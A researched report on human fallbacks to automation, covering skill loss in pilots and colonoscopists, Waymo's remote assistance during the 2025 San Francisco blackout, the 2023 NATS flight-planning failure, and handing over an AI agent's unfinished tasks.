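If a hospital's scan-reading software goes down for a day, doctors may miss tumours for different reasons. An experienced doctor may be out of practice, while a recently qualified one may never have read scans without the software. Either may also look less carefully than they could because they are used to the software catching mistakes. Practice can restore a lost skill, but a doctor who never learned to read scans alone needs teaching, and one who has stopped looking carefully may need neither practice nor teaching.

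Researchers can detect a lost skill by testing experienced people without help before they start using a tool and again after months or years with it. They also need a comparison group that never got the tool, in case performance changed for some other reason. They can test whether newcomers fail to learn by randomly assigning some to train with the tool and others without it, then testing everyone without it. Low effort is harder to isolate, but skipped or rushed questions are one sign of it. Another is performance that recovers as soon as people have a reason to try, such as a bonus for correct answers, because a bonus can't restore a lost skill. Many studies test people only once, after they have used the tool, so a low score could have any of these causes.

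### Which flying skills last

*Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) discusses a 2014 NASA experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with various parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience. All had learned to fly without an autopilot or a flight director, a display that shows pilots how to move the controls. Only two still practised this even occasionally.

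The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact. On the final approach with neither aid, one pilot drifted too far to the side of the path and two drifted too far above or below it. They noticed quickly and broke off the landing.

The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the flight computer, only one pilot got through the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant navigation error. Seven misjudged the point where they should have abandoned the approach, and three descended below the published minimum altitude.

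The researchers also disabled the cockpit's failure warnings without telling the pilots, then gave them false readings. All 16 pilots noticed a problem with the altimeter, but 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed display was wrong, a fault similar to the one on Air France 447, 15 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Eight of them triggered the warning at least four times.

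Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often during the flights made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots keep these skills if they follow along mentally while the computer navigates, and lose them if they don't. But distractible pilots might do worse in a simulator just because they are paying less attention that day. The experiment tested each pilot once, without a record of how well they had navigated earlier in their careers, so it can't separate lost skill from inattention.

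*Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, seems at first to contradict the result on hand-flying. The study had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand with only basic instruments, and measured how far they strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

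Much of the conflict comes from what each team counted. The NASA researchers recorded a course error only when the needle on the pilot's instrument reached the end of its scale. A pilot whose typical deviation grew from a tenth of the scale to a third would look much worse in Haslbeck and Hoermann's data but would show no errors in NASA's. The results are compatible if hand-flying becomes less precise but remains usable. It is still unclear how much the lost precision matters in a real emergency. Airlines also don't assign pilots to fleets at random, so part of the long-haul difference may have another cause.

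Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to a set standard, had them stop flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had faded little, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight. This is a problem for human fallbacks because handling an unusual handback depends heavily on working out what has gone wrong.

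### The dispute over colonoscopy

A colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors use it partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can now mark suspected growths on the screen, but the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove, so researchers can switch the software off and see how often the doctor finds at least one adenoma without its help.

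*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced it in late 2021. In the three months before, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, when the clinics used AI only on some days, the same doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients examined on days without it. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of this kind.

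One objection is that the patients had changed. Those examined after the clinics introduced AI were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall in the rate. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the patients probably differed in other ways too, and notes that the researchers did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

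That missing figure matters because the clinics had become much busier. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more tired or spent less time on each patient.

Another objection, raised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), is that the study's other measures are hard to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill. The average number of adenomas per patient fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas showed no clear change. The first result is weak support for the objection, because the drop is about a fifth, the same proportion as the fall in the main measure. The second is stronger support, but doctors found only about 50 advanced adenomas before and 40 after,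 too few to reveal a modest decline, and these growths tend to be larger and easier to see.

One result in the paper suggests that something besides AI affected detection. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. If the software helps, the rate should have risen. The workload or the mix of patients may have lowered detection both with and without AI, although the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined from using it.

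The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and three months is a short time for them to lose a skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues also think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when working without AI, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. If this explanation is right, the study detected a change in effort or attention rather than the deskilling in its title.

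### Studies that found no decline

Okumura and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and the researchers matched patients in the two kinds of room by their characteristics, which left 4,712 examinations. The doctors did not get worse at detecting adenomas without AI. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the study improved, and the others stayed about the same.

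This study is larger and longer than the Polish one, but it has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the result, notes that the team included developers of the software and that the study left out beginners.

Henry and East raised a different concern in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). They noted that doctors had found invasive cancer about twice as often in the rooms without AI, and suggested that the software might distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Okumura team answered that the numbers were small and that the patients probably differed in unmeasured ways. That is plausible, but unmeasured differences large enough to double the cancer rate could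 also hide a decline in skill. The team accepts that definite conclusions about deskilling are not yet possible.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens when AI is removed completely. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after, but that rise disappeared after adjustment for differences between the patients.

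Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary: it appears while doctors alternate between working with and without AI, and fades once the AI is removed. A change in habits would produce this pattern. But their own result does not rule out some loss of skill, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

### A trial that could settle it

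Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. But any lasting loss of skill would carry over into the period without AI and make the two periods look alike.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a design that avoids this. Every team eventually receives the tool, but in random order, so at any moment some teams have used it for a long time, some have just started and some are still waiting. An event like the Polish suspension would affect all the teams at once. If unaided performance fell only in teams that had the tool, and fell further the longer they had used it, the tool would be the likely cause. The researchers could also randomly assign some teams to extra practice to see whether the practice prevented the decline.

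Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of six percentage points from 28.4%, a simple comparison needs about 820 colonoscopies in each group. For a fall of three points, it needs about 3,400. Both numbers would have to be higher in practice because one doctor's examinations tend to have similar results.

The trial would also need to separate skill from effort. For example, doctors could take an occasional test on recorded examinations, knowing that their accuracy counted. Those who still did well on the test but found fewer adenomas in daily work would probably have kept the skill and stopped using it fully.

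### Minutes after the help ends

Experiments on the general public have found that people perform worse without AI after using it very briefly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,222 people in total. Some participants worked through a series of problems with a chatbot that already had the solutions, while others worked without it. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to do alone.

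| Task | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07* |
| Reading comprehension | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

*This difference could be due to chance.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but weak participants could meet that threshold with the chatbot's answers. In the second experiment, they first screened people with problems to solve without help, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

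People who had used AI were more likely to skip problems, which suggests they were trying less hard. But even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, those problems would account for only about half of the gap between the groups in each experiment. They may also have tried less hard on the problems they attempted, since their pay did not depend on correct answers. The comparison group had also just done a dozen or so minutes of unaided practice, so part of the gap may be learning that the AI group missed.

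How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who asked mainly for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. The two groups had done about equally well beforehand, but they chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison doesn't prove that hints are harmless.

These experiments are weak evidence of what happens to a professional over years. The participants had 10 to 15 minutes with the AI and took the test immediately. The effect can't keep adding up at the same rate, because if every 15-minute session took another six points off their score, they would be unable to solve any fractions after a little over three hours. It may wear off by the next morning, or a small part of it may last and accumulate. Professionals also have skills built up over decades, continue to use some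 of them, and have more reason to try when the help stops. But a 15-minute experiment would not detect a skill that fades by a few per cent a year.

Earlier tools give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, that found calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also point out that a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can do that reasoning too.

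### Learning with the tool switched on

There is stronger evidence that AI can stop newcomers from learning than that it takes skills away from experts, because researchers can randomly assign learners to use AI or not and see the result within days. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 programming students who used AI with 26 who did not. The AI group did better on the task (0.89 against 0.69) but worse on quizzes about the material, both straight afterwards (0.41 against 0.53) and two days later (0.39 against 0.52). Both groups forgot very little between the quizzes, so the AI group had learned less in the first place.

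Twelve of the AI users couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with one student in the other group. A programmer who remembered that little would have to read the code as if it were unfamiliar before taking it over.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several experiments. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who were given AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library, though some ways of using it seemed to preserve learning. Bastani and colleagues found that secondary-school pupils who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse when working alone, but that this harm was largely avoided with a version designed to guide them. Karny and colleagues found no later loss of skill.

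Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested 124 people on logic puzzles before, during and after a 20-minute period in which some could buy AI hints. People tended to get faster with or without AI. Those without it improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute and those with cheap hints by 1.32, but the difference was only weakly significant. How long people worked alone before asking for a hint predicted how much they learned, while the number of hints they requested did not.

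Wu and colleagues also found that AI users later did worse alone than their scores during the AI period suggested. An employer who judges human fallbacks by their everyday work with AI will probably also overestimate how well they would do without it.

Learning colonoscopy with AI may even help doctors perform better without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked at the first 1,000 unaided examinations by each of six newly trained doctors. The three who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the three who had trained without it in 30.3%. This comparison is less precise than the total of 6,000 patients suggests, because each group had only three doctors and they were not assigned at random. Individual doctors vary widely. The experienced doctors in the Norwegian study found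 polyps in between 12% and 37% of their patients before any of them used AI.

If the benefit is real, it may come from the boxes the software draws around suspected growths while the trainee is looking at the same images. The boxes give the trainee hundreds of examples of what to look for. A chatbot that supplies a finished program gives a student much less reason to look at how the program works.

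### How much practice keeps which skill

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that restoring the practice automation displaced is, in principle, a straightforward remedy for a lost skill. How much practice people need depends on the skill. The aviation experiments suggest that pilots who learned hand-flying well can stay competent with occasional practice but need more frequent practice to stay precise. Skills such as navigation and diagnosing faults seem to need regular use however well pilots first learned them.

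US rules partly reflect this difference. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years may still fly alone in good visibility, but flying on instruments requires practice within the past six months. Leonidov reports that regulators require airline pilots to be checked about once a year but don't require manual practice in between. Since 2017, the US regulator has recommended that airlines let pilots disconnect the autopilot when doing so is safe.

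No one knows exactly how often pilots should practise. Leonidov estimates it with a formula for forgetting:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

Here R(t) is the skill left after t months without practice, and λ is the rate of forgetting. If people lose 30% of a skill in four months, λ is about 0.09, and they fall below 80% of their original level after two and a half months. If they lose only 15% in four months, they reach that point after five and a half months. Leonidov takes the 30% figure from the NASA experiment, but that experiment tested each pilot only once and so couldn't measure a rate of forgetting. The formula is useful for seeing how much these times depend on λ, which researchers would have to measure separately for each skill.

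Practice also has to include the part of the job that automation took over. In the NASA study, 11 of the 16 pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on, so they practised controlling the plane by hand while still following the display's guidance. Seven said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in training, yet they handled the false readings no better than the other pilots. Their training may have covered only a few familiar faults, a weakness that the surprise experiments with pilots also showed.

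The obvious equivalent in medicine is regular sessions without AI. Doctors at the Polish clinics already did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and detection in those examinations still fell. At the Japanese centre, where half of the rooms had no AI, detection held steady. If the Polish decline was real and came from inattention, more unaided examinations alone might not fix it, and doctors might need feedback on what they had missed.

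Unaided sessions can also lead doctors to miss polyps. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before they had AI and 39.5% with it. If they did one examination in ten without AI, they would find polyps in about eight fewer patients per 1,000. The experienced doctors did no better with AI, so their patients would lose little if they practised without it. Where a decision can wait, as with a stored scan, a doctor could answer before seeing the AI's answer, which keeps the practice and most of the benefit.

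Simulator checks let people practise dangerous situations safely and reveal who can no longer cope. But a yearly check does little to maintain a skill that fades in a few months. People can also rehearse for a known date, so a pass doesn't show what they could do unprepared on an ordinary night. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest building practice into the work instead, for example by having long-haul pilots also fly short-haul routes, where they take off and land more often.

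### When the trained generation retires

All these remedies depend on people having once learned the skill. The NASA pilots had all learned to navigate and fly by hand before they relied on automation, and the researchers warned that their findings might not hold if airlines cut back that training. Bainbridge had foreseen the same problem for operators of automated plants.

Turnover alone could erode the skill quickly. If careers last 30 years and retirements are evenly spread, a third of the workforce will be new within ten years. If none of the newcomers learn to work unaided, one handback in three would then go to someone who had never had the skill, even if every older colleague had fully kept it. Meanwhile, the people who could teach it would be retiring.

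Refresher courses won't help people who never learned the skill. Newcomers would have to reach a set standard without the tool before relying on it, or learn with a version that makes them do the reasoning, like the guided mathematics tutor. The colonoscopy trainees' results suggest that training may not need to exclude AI altogether.

A missing skill is also harder to notice when people never learned it than when they have lost it. If an experienced doctor gets worse, the hospital can compare the new results with the old ones, but a newcomer has no earlier record. Employers therefore need to test newcomers without AI against a fixed standard, and they should set that standard while they still have staff who learned to do the job without it.

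## Remote assistants and standby systems under strain

Even a skilled, well-informed and quick fallback can fail if hundreds of systems need it in the same hour, or if the fault that stopped the main system also stops the fallback. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco overwhelmed the people who assist Waymo's robotaxis. In August 2023 a single flight plan shut down a British air traffic control system and, seconds later, its backup.

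### How remote assistance works

Waymo's cars drive themselves, with nobody on board to take over. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle across its lane, it can send a question to a remote assistant. The assistant answers or suggests a path, then moves on to another car's request. The car does all the steering and braking, and its software can reject the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. With about one assistant for every 43 cars, the arrangement works only if few cars need help at the same moment.

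Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that if a truck's request for remote help goes unanswered, the truck will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. In response to the same inquiry, Tesla wrote that its assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort, and Zoox wrote that it may reduce the number of robotaxis available when its assistants are busy. Waymo wrote that its assistants answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that its cars usually resolve the situation without help before the answer arrives.

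An assistant therefore has an easier job than a driver who must take over a Level 3 car within seconds. But *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies in the inquiry refused to say how often assistants step in. Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate fallback coverage for any of these companies.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive, and traffic lights went dark across the city.

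Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, though, a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to cross. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, when its fleet was smaller.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that its cars had little trouble for the first few hours, but that at about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back.

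During a blackout in San Francisco, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the reply, "All locations are clear," came at 8:24 p.m. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout.

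The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told a city hearing in March that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The power cut that caused the surge also reached some of Waymo's own buildings.

### Counting cars and stoppages

Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages between noon and 11 p.m., when only 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. SFCTA writes that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, but that figure is the number of stoppages. The regulator defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, so a car that stalled at three junctions counts three times. The average was 1.9 stoppages per car, though some cars may not have stalled at all.

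Even the number of stoppages is an uncertain measure of the trouble at dark traffic lights. Waymo points out that the count includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that only a manual review could show whether each car needed help.

More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. SFCTA's count of at least 63 retrievals is consistent with this, since 63 is just under 4% of the 1,593 stoppages. Some of those 63 cars had parked out of the way of traffic, and emergency workers moved at least two of them. The 96% figure doesn't show whether the cars drove on soon enough, and at the hearing Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

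### Whether to stop sooner or ask less

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure", saying Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they had trouble. Waymo told the hearing that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

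William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have resolved the jams if they had been free to cross without the confirmation check. The 7,000 crossings give this view some support, but Waymo has not said how many of them came after an assistant's answer.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith questions whether a car should count as Level 4 if it pauses in a traffic lane when a human driver would not. Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to exclude such stops.

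Waymo has since made changes that address both criticisms. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. They can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more information and reduces the number of requests they send. The company told the city that it had increased training for hotline staff and set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

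The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo for its procedures for major disruptions before approving the company's expansion to more of California in August 2026. San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled cars might block its buses and trams, as they had blocked streets in San Francisco. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the protest, partly because another state agency decides whether the cars can drive safely on public roads.

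By then Waymo's cars had jammed San Francisco's streets again, this time in heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026. Dozens got stuck, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Marking blackouts on the map doesn't help with this kind of jam. Lurie then asked the state for standards that would cover major events as well as emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

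### How a queue gets out of hand

Suppose 1,500 cars ask for help at the same moment, 70 assistants are free, and each answer takes one minute. The assistants can answer 70 cars a minute, so the last cars wait about 21 minutes. The average wait is more than ten minutes, even though every assistant is working at their usual speed.

The one-minute answer time is an assumption, and with ten-second answers the queue would clear in less than four minutes. The 70 assistants are Waymo's worldwide figure for February 2026, and they serve every city, so San Francisco could not have had all of them. The real requests also came in over several hours, and Waymo hasn't published how many there were.

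The timing of requests matters more than their total number. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute answer and had occurred at an even rate between noon and 11 p.m., they would have kept about 11 assistants busy. If they had all occurred within one hour, they would have required 117.

Waits can also grow sharply without any sudden surge. For requests that arrive at random but at a steady average rate, planners of call centres use a standard result, the Erlang C formula:

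average wait = P × s / (c − a)

Here c is the number of assistants, s is the average time an answer takes, and a is the average number of assistants who are busy. P is the chance that a new request finds all of them busy, which the formula calculates from c and a. As demand rises, P goes up and c − a shrinks towards zero, so the wait grows for both reasons. With 70 assistants and answers that take a minute on average, the results are:

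| Requests per minute | Chance of having to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 5% | 0.2 seconds |
| 63 | 29% | 2.5 seconds |
| 67 | 62% | 12 seconds |
| 69 | 86% | 52 seconds |

Going from 63 to 69 requests a minute increases demand by less than 10% but makes the average wait about twenty times as long. At 77 a minute, the assistants can't keep up. The queue grows by seven cars a minute, and after an hour 420 cars are waiting, each for about six minutes.

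Small teams cope less well with random surges in requests. When assistants are busy 90% of the time, cars wait an average of 62 seconds for a team of seven, compared with 2.5 seconds for a team of 70. Waymo passes each request only to an assistant certified for that type, so a small specialised team could fall behind while other assistants are free.

Waiting cars can also generate new requests, because when one blocks a junction, the cars behind it may request help too. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage would by itself. If one car is holding up ten others, an assistant should answer it first, but software that treats every car separately cannot identify that car.

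### A fast answer that was wrong

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its two stop arms, so the law required traffic to wait. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

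The car had stopped correctly and sent the right question to an assistant who was free to answer it. The time budget was long enough and the controls worked, but the assistant's information or judgement was wrong. The NTSB has not yet established why. Markey's office raises slow communication as a possible cause, but Waymo puts the usual one-way delay to its US centres at about 150 milliseconds. A normal delay would not explain the mistake, because the bus was standing still with its signals on.

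Markey's office also cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars reject dangerous advice. A car can reject advice only if its own software has good evidence against it, but it tends to request help when its evidence is weak. This safeguard is therefore least reliable when the car most needs help.

The case also complicates the lesson of the blackout. A car that waits too long for an answer at a dark traffic light blocks the road, but waiting is the right thing to do beside a school bus, and this car would probably have done better with no answer than with the one it received. Waymo therefore has to decide for each type of question whether a car should go ahead without an answer. It had already recalled the software of 3,067 cars in December 2025 over similar incidents, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing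 Austin school bus* reports another incident on 25 March.

### The flight plan that stopped both systems

Airlines send a flight plan for every flight through British airspace. A computer system at NATS, the UK's air traffic control company, works out which part of each route lies in that airspace and passes the details to controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris shut the system down on 28 August 2023.

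The software found the point where the flight would enter British airspace and then searched for the point where it would leave. It selected DVL, the code for Deauville in France. But DVL in the airline's original plan referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace long before entering it. The system treated the plan as corrupt and disconnected itself, as its designers had intended, to keep false data from controllers.

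The backup took over immediately, received the same plan, ran the same software and disconnected itself too. Both systems were out of action about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, because NATS had intended the backup mainly for hardware faults. The software had handled more than 15 million plans before this combination of circumstances arose. If two independent systems each failed on one plan in 15 million, both would fail on the same plan about once in 225 trillion. But the two systems ran identical software, so any plan that stopped the first in this way was certain to stop the second. No record of reliable service by either system could have revealed this common-cause failure.

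NATS could still use an older method, typing the flight plans in by hand. The Stack's *Legacy airlines exposing the tech meltdown behind bank holiday flight chaos* reports that the company had used a manual system from the late 1990s and automated it in 2004. By 2023, staff typed only to correct the few plans the computer rejected, and the main control centre had seven terminals for this work. They could enter about 60 plans an hour, compared with about 800 for the automatic system at busy times. If airlines had continued to send 800 an hour, after four hours there would have been a backlog of 2,960 plans, which would have taken 49 hours to type in.

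NATS therefore restricted departures, first to 360 flights an hour and two hours later to 30. Staff used most of their typing capacity to update details of aircraft already in the air. The review found no reported safety incidents caused by the failure, so the manual fallback recovered the situation safely. But the failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people and cost an estimated £75 million to £100 million.

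The repair took hours because the plan that triggered the failure stayed at the front of the queue. Whenever engineers reconnected the system, it received the plan and shut down again. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. Nobody asked the manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure began, and its engineers then found the solution in about 30 minutes.

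### Backup software that rarely runs

Some software engineers would rather have no fallback than one that seldom runs. Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at Amazon, makes this case in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*. Fallback code is hard to test under realistic conditions, so its faults can stay hidden for years, then surface in an emergency. The fallback may also add load to another part of the system when that part has the least spare capacity.

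Gabrielson's example comes from Amazon's website in about 2001. Each web server kept its own copy of the delivery times and queried a central database if that copy became unavailable. This worked while only a few servers needed the database. When the copies failed on all the servers at around the same time, their queries overwhelmed the database, and the whole website went down. Amazon's warehouses needed the same database, so they stopped too. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the delivery times.

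Gabrielson recommends spending the effort on making the main method more reliable. If a second method is necessary, both should do real work all the time, so that engineers know each one works and how much it can handle. NATS's typists did not meet this standard, because they practised the method every day but never near full volume.

### Hospitals that return to paper

A hospital that loses its computers usually goes back to paper charts, telephone calls and handwritten orders. Staff may know these procedures well enough for a few patients, but a cyberattack makes every ward use them at once. Test results arrive more slowly, and nurses can't look up a patient's allergies.

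McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023, *Hacked to Pieces?*) studied US hospitals hit by ransomware, which locks computers until the owner pays. They estimated that deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100 among older patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme, who were already in hospital when an attack began. This is among the most direct evidence of what happens to patients when hospitals return to older methods. It doesn't isolate the effect of working on paper, because an attack can also disable scanners and laboratory equipment and force staff to move patients.

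Ambulances can take new patients to neighbouring hospitals, which makes those hospitals part of the fallback. Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments in San Diego near a hospital group hit by a cyberattack in 2021. Between the four weeks before the attack and the four weeks after it began, confirmed strokes at the two departments rose from 22 to 47, and patients who left without seeing a doctor rose from 158 to 360. The departments' own computers worked normally, but the attack had used up their spare capacity.

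### Diversity, spare capacity and slowing down

If a backup runs a copy of the main system's software, an input that triggers a fault in one will trigger it in the other. A backup with different software can avoid this. It would probably have helped NATS, whose written requirements covered duplicate codes. The manufacturer's programmers missed that requirement, but a second team working from the same document might have caught it. Different software would not have helped if the requirement had been missing, and it does not help when a backup is too slow. It is also expensive to build and check, so NATS uses it only for its most critical systems, such as radar and radio.

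A simpler protection would have been to keep the backup from receiving the flight plan that had just stopped the main system. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have done this, but NATS pointed out that the software could not tell whether one plan or many were at fault.

Spare capacity helps most with moderate surges, as the queue table suggests. A few extra assistants can cut a wait from 52 seconds to 2.5, but answering 1,500 simultaneous requests within two minutes would take 750 assistants. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to type in plans at 80% of the computer's capacity. Even if these staff could prevent the entire cost of a failure like the one in 2023, they would pay for themselves only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also expected so much typing to introduce dangerous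 errors, and the reviewers accepted that the expense was not justified.

Slowing the main system works when tasks that have not started can wait. NATS could hold aircraft on the ground but not those already in the air, so it had to act before too many had taken off. A robotaxi company can likewise stop accepting new passengers as soon as requests for help arrive faster than they are answered. In the example with 77 requests a minute, 385 cars are waiting after 55 minutes, which is how long Waymo took to suspend service after the surge began. If the company stopped the backlog from growing after five minutes, only 35 would be waiting. Refusing new passengers strands people who need a ride during a blackout, and a company that does so at every small surge will strand them unnecessarily.

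## Whether other models and engineers can finish an agent's work

Refusing new work does not help with tasks already under way. When an AI agent stops partway through a task, another model or an engineer has to finish it from whatever state the agent left it in.

### What an agent leaves behind

*Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The user confirms which invoice to pay, the agent pays it, and another model takes over before the receipt is sent. The second model will pay twice if it restarts the task, and will leave the receipt unsent if it sees the payment and reports success.

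When an agent that writes software hands back an unfinished task, some files may contain finished changes and others partial ones. The agent may also have left programs running, updated part of a database, or posted messages that colleagues have since acted on. The files show what it changed, but often not why, or what it tried and abandoned.

*Belayer* (2026), which describes a system for restoring interrupted agents, divides the state into files, running programs and outside systems. Engineers can restore the first two from a saved copy. Outside systems are harder. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that payments and messages often have no literal undo once they have left the agent's control. Engineers can then only compensate by taking another action to offset the original one.

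| What the agent did | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a file | Restore the earlier version | Work that others based on the edited file |
| Changed a database record | Restore the old value | Decisions people made from the wrong value |
| Paid an invoice | Ask for a refund | Fees, delay, or a recipient who refuses |
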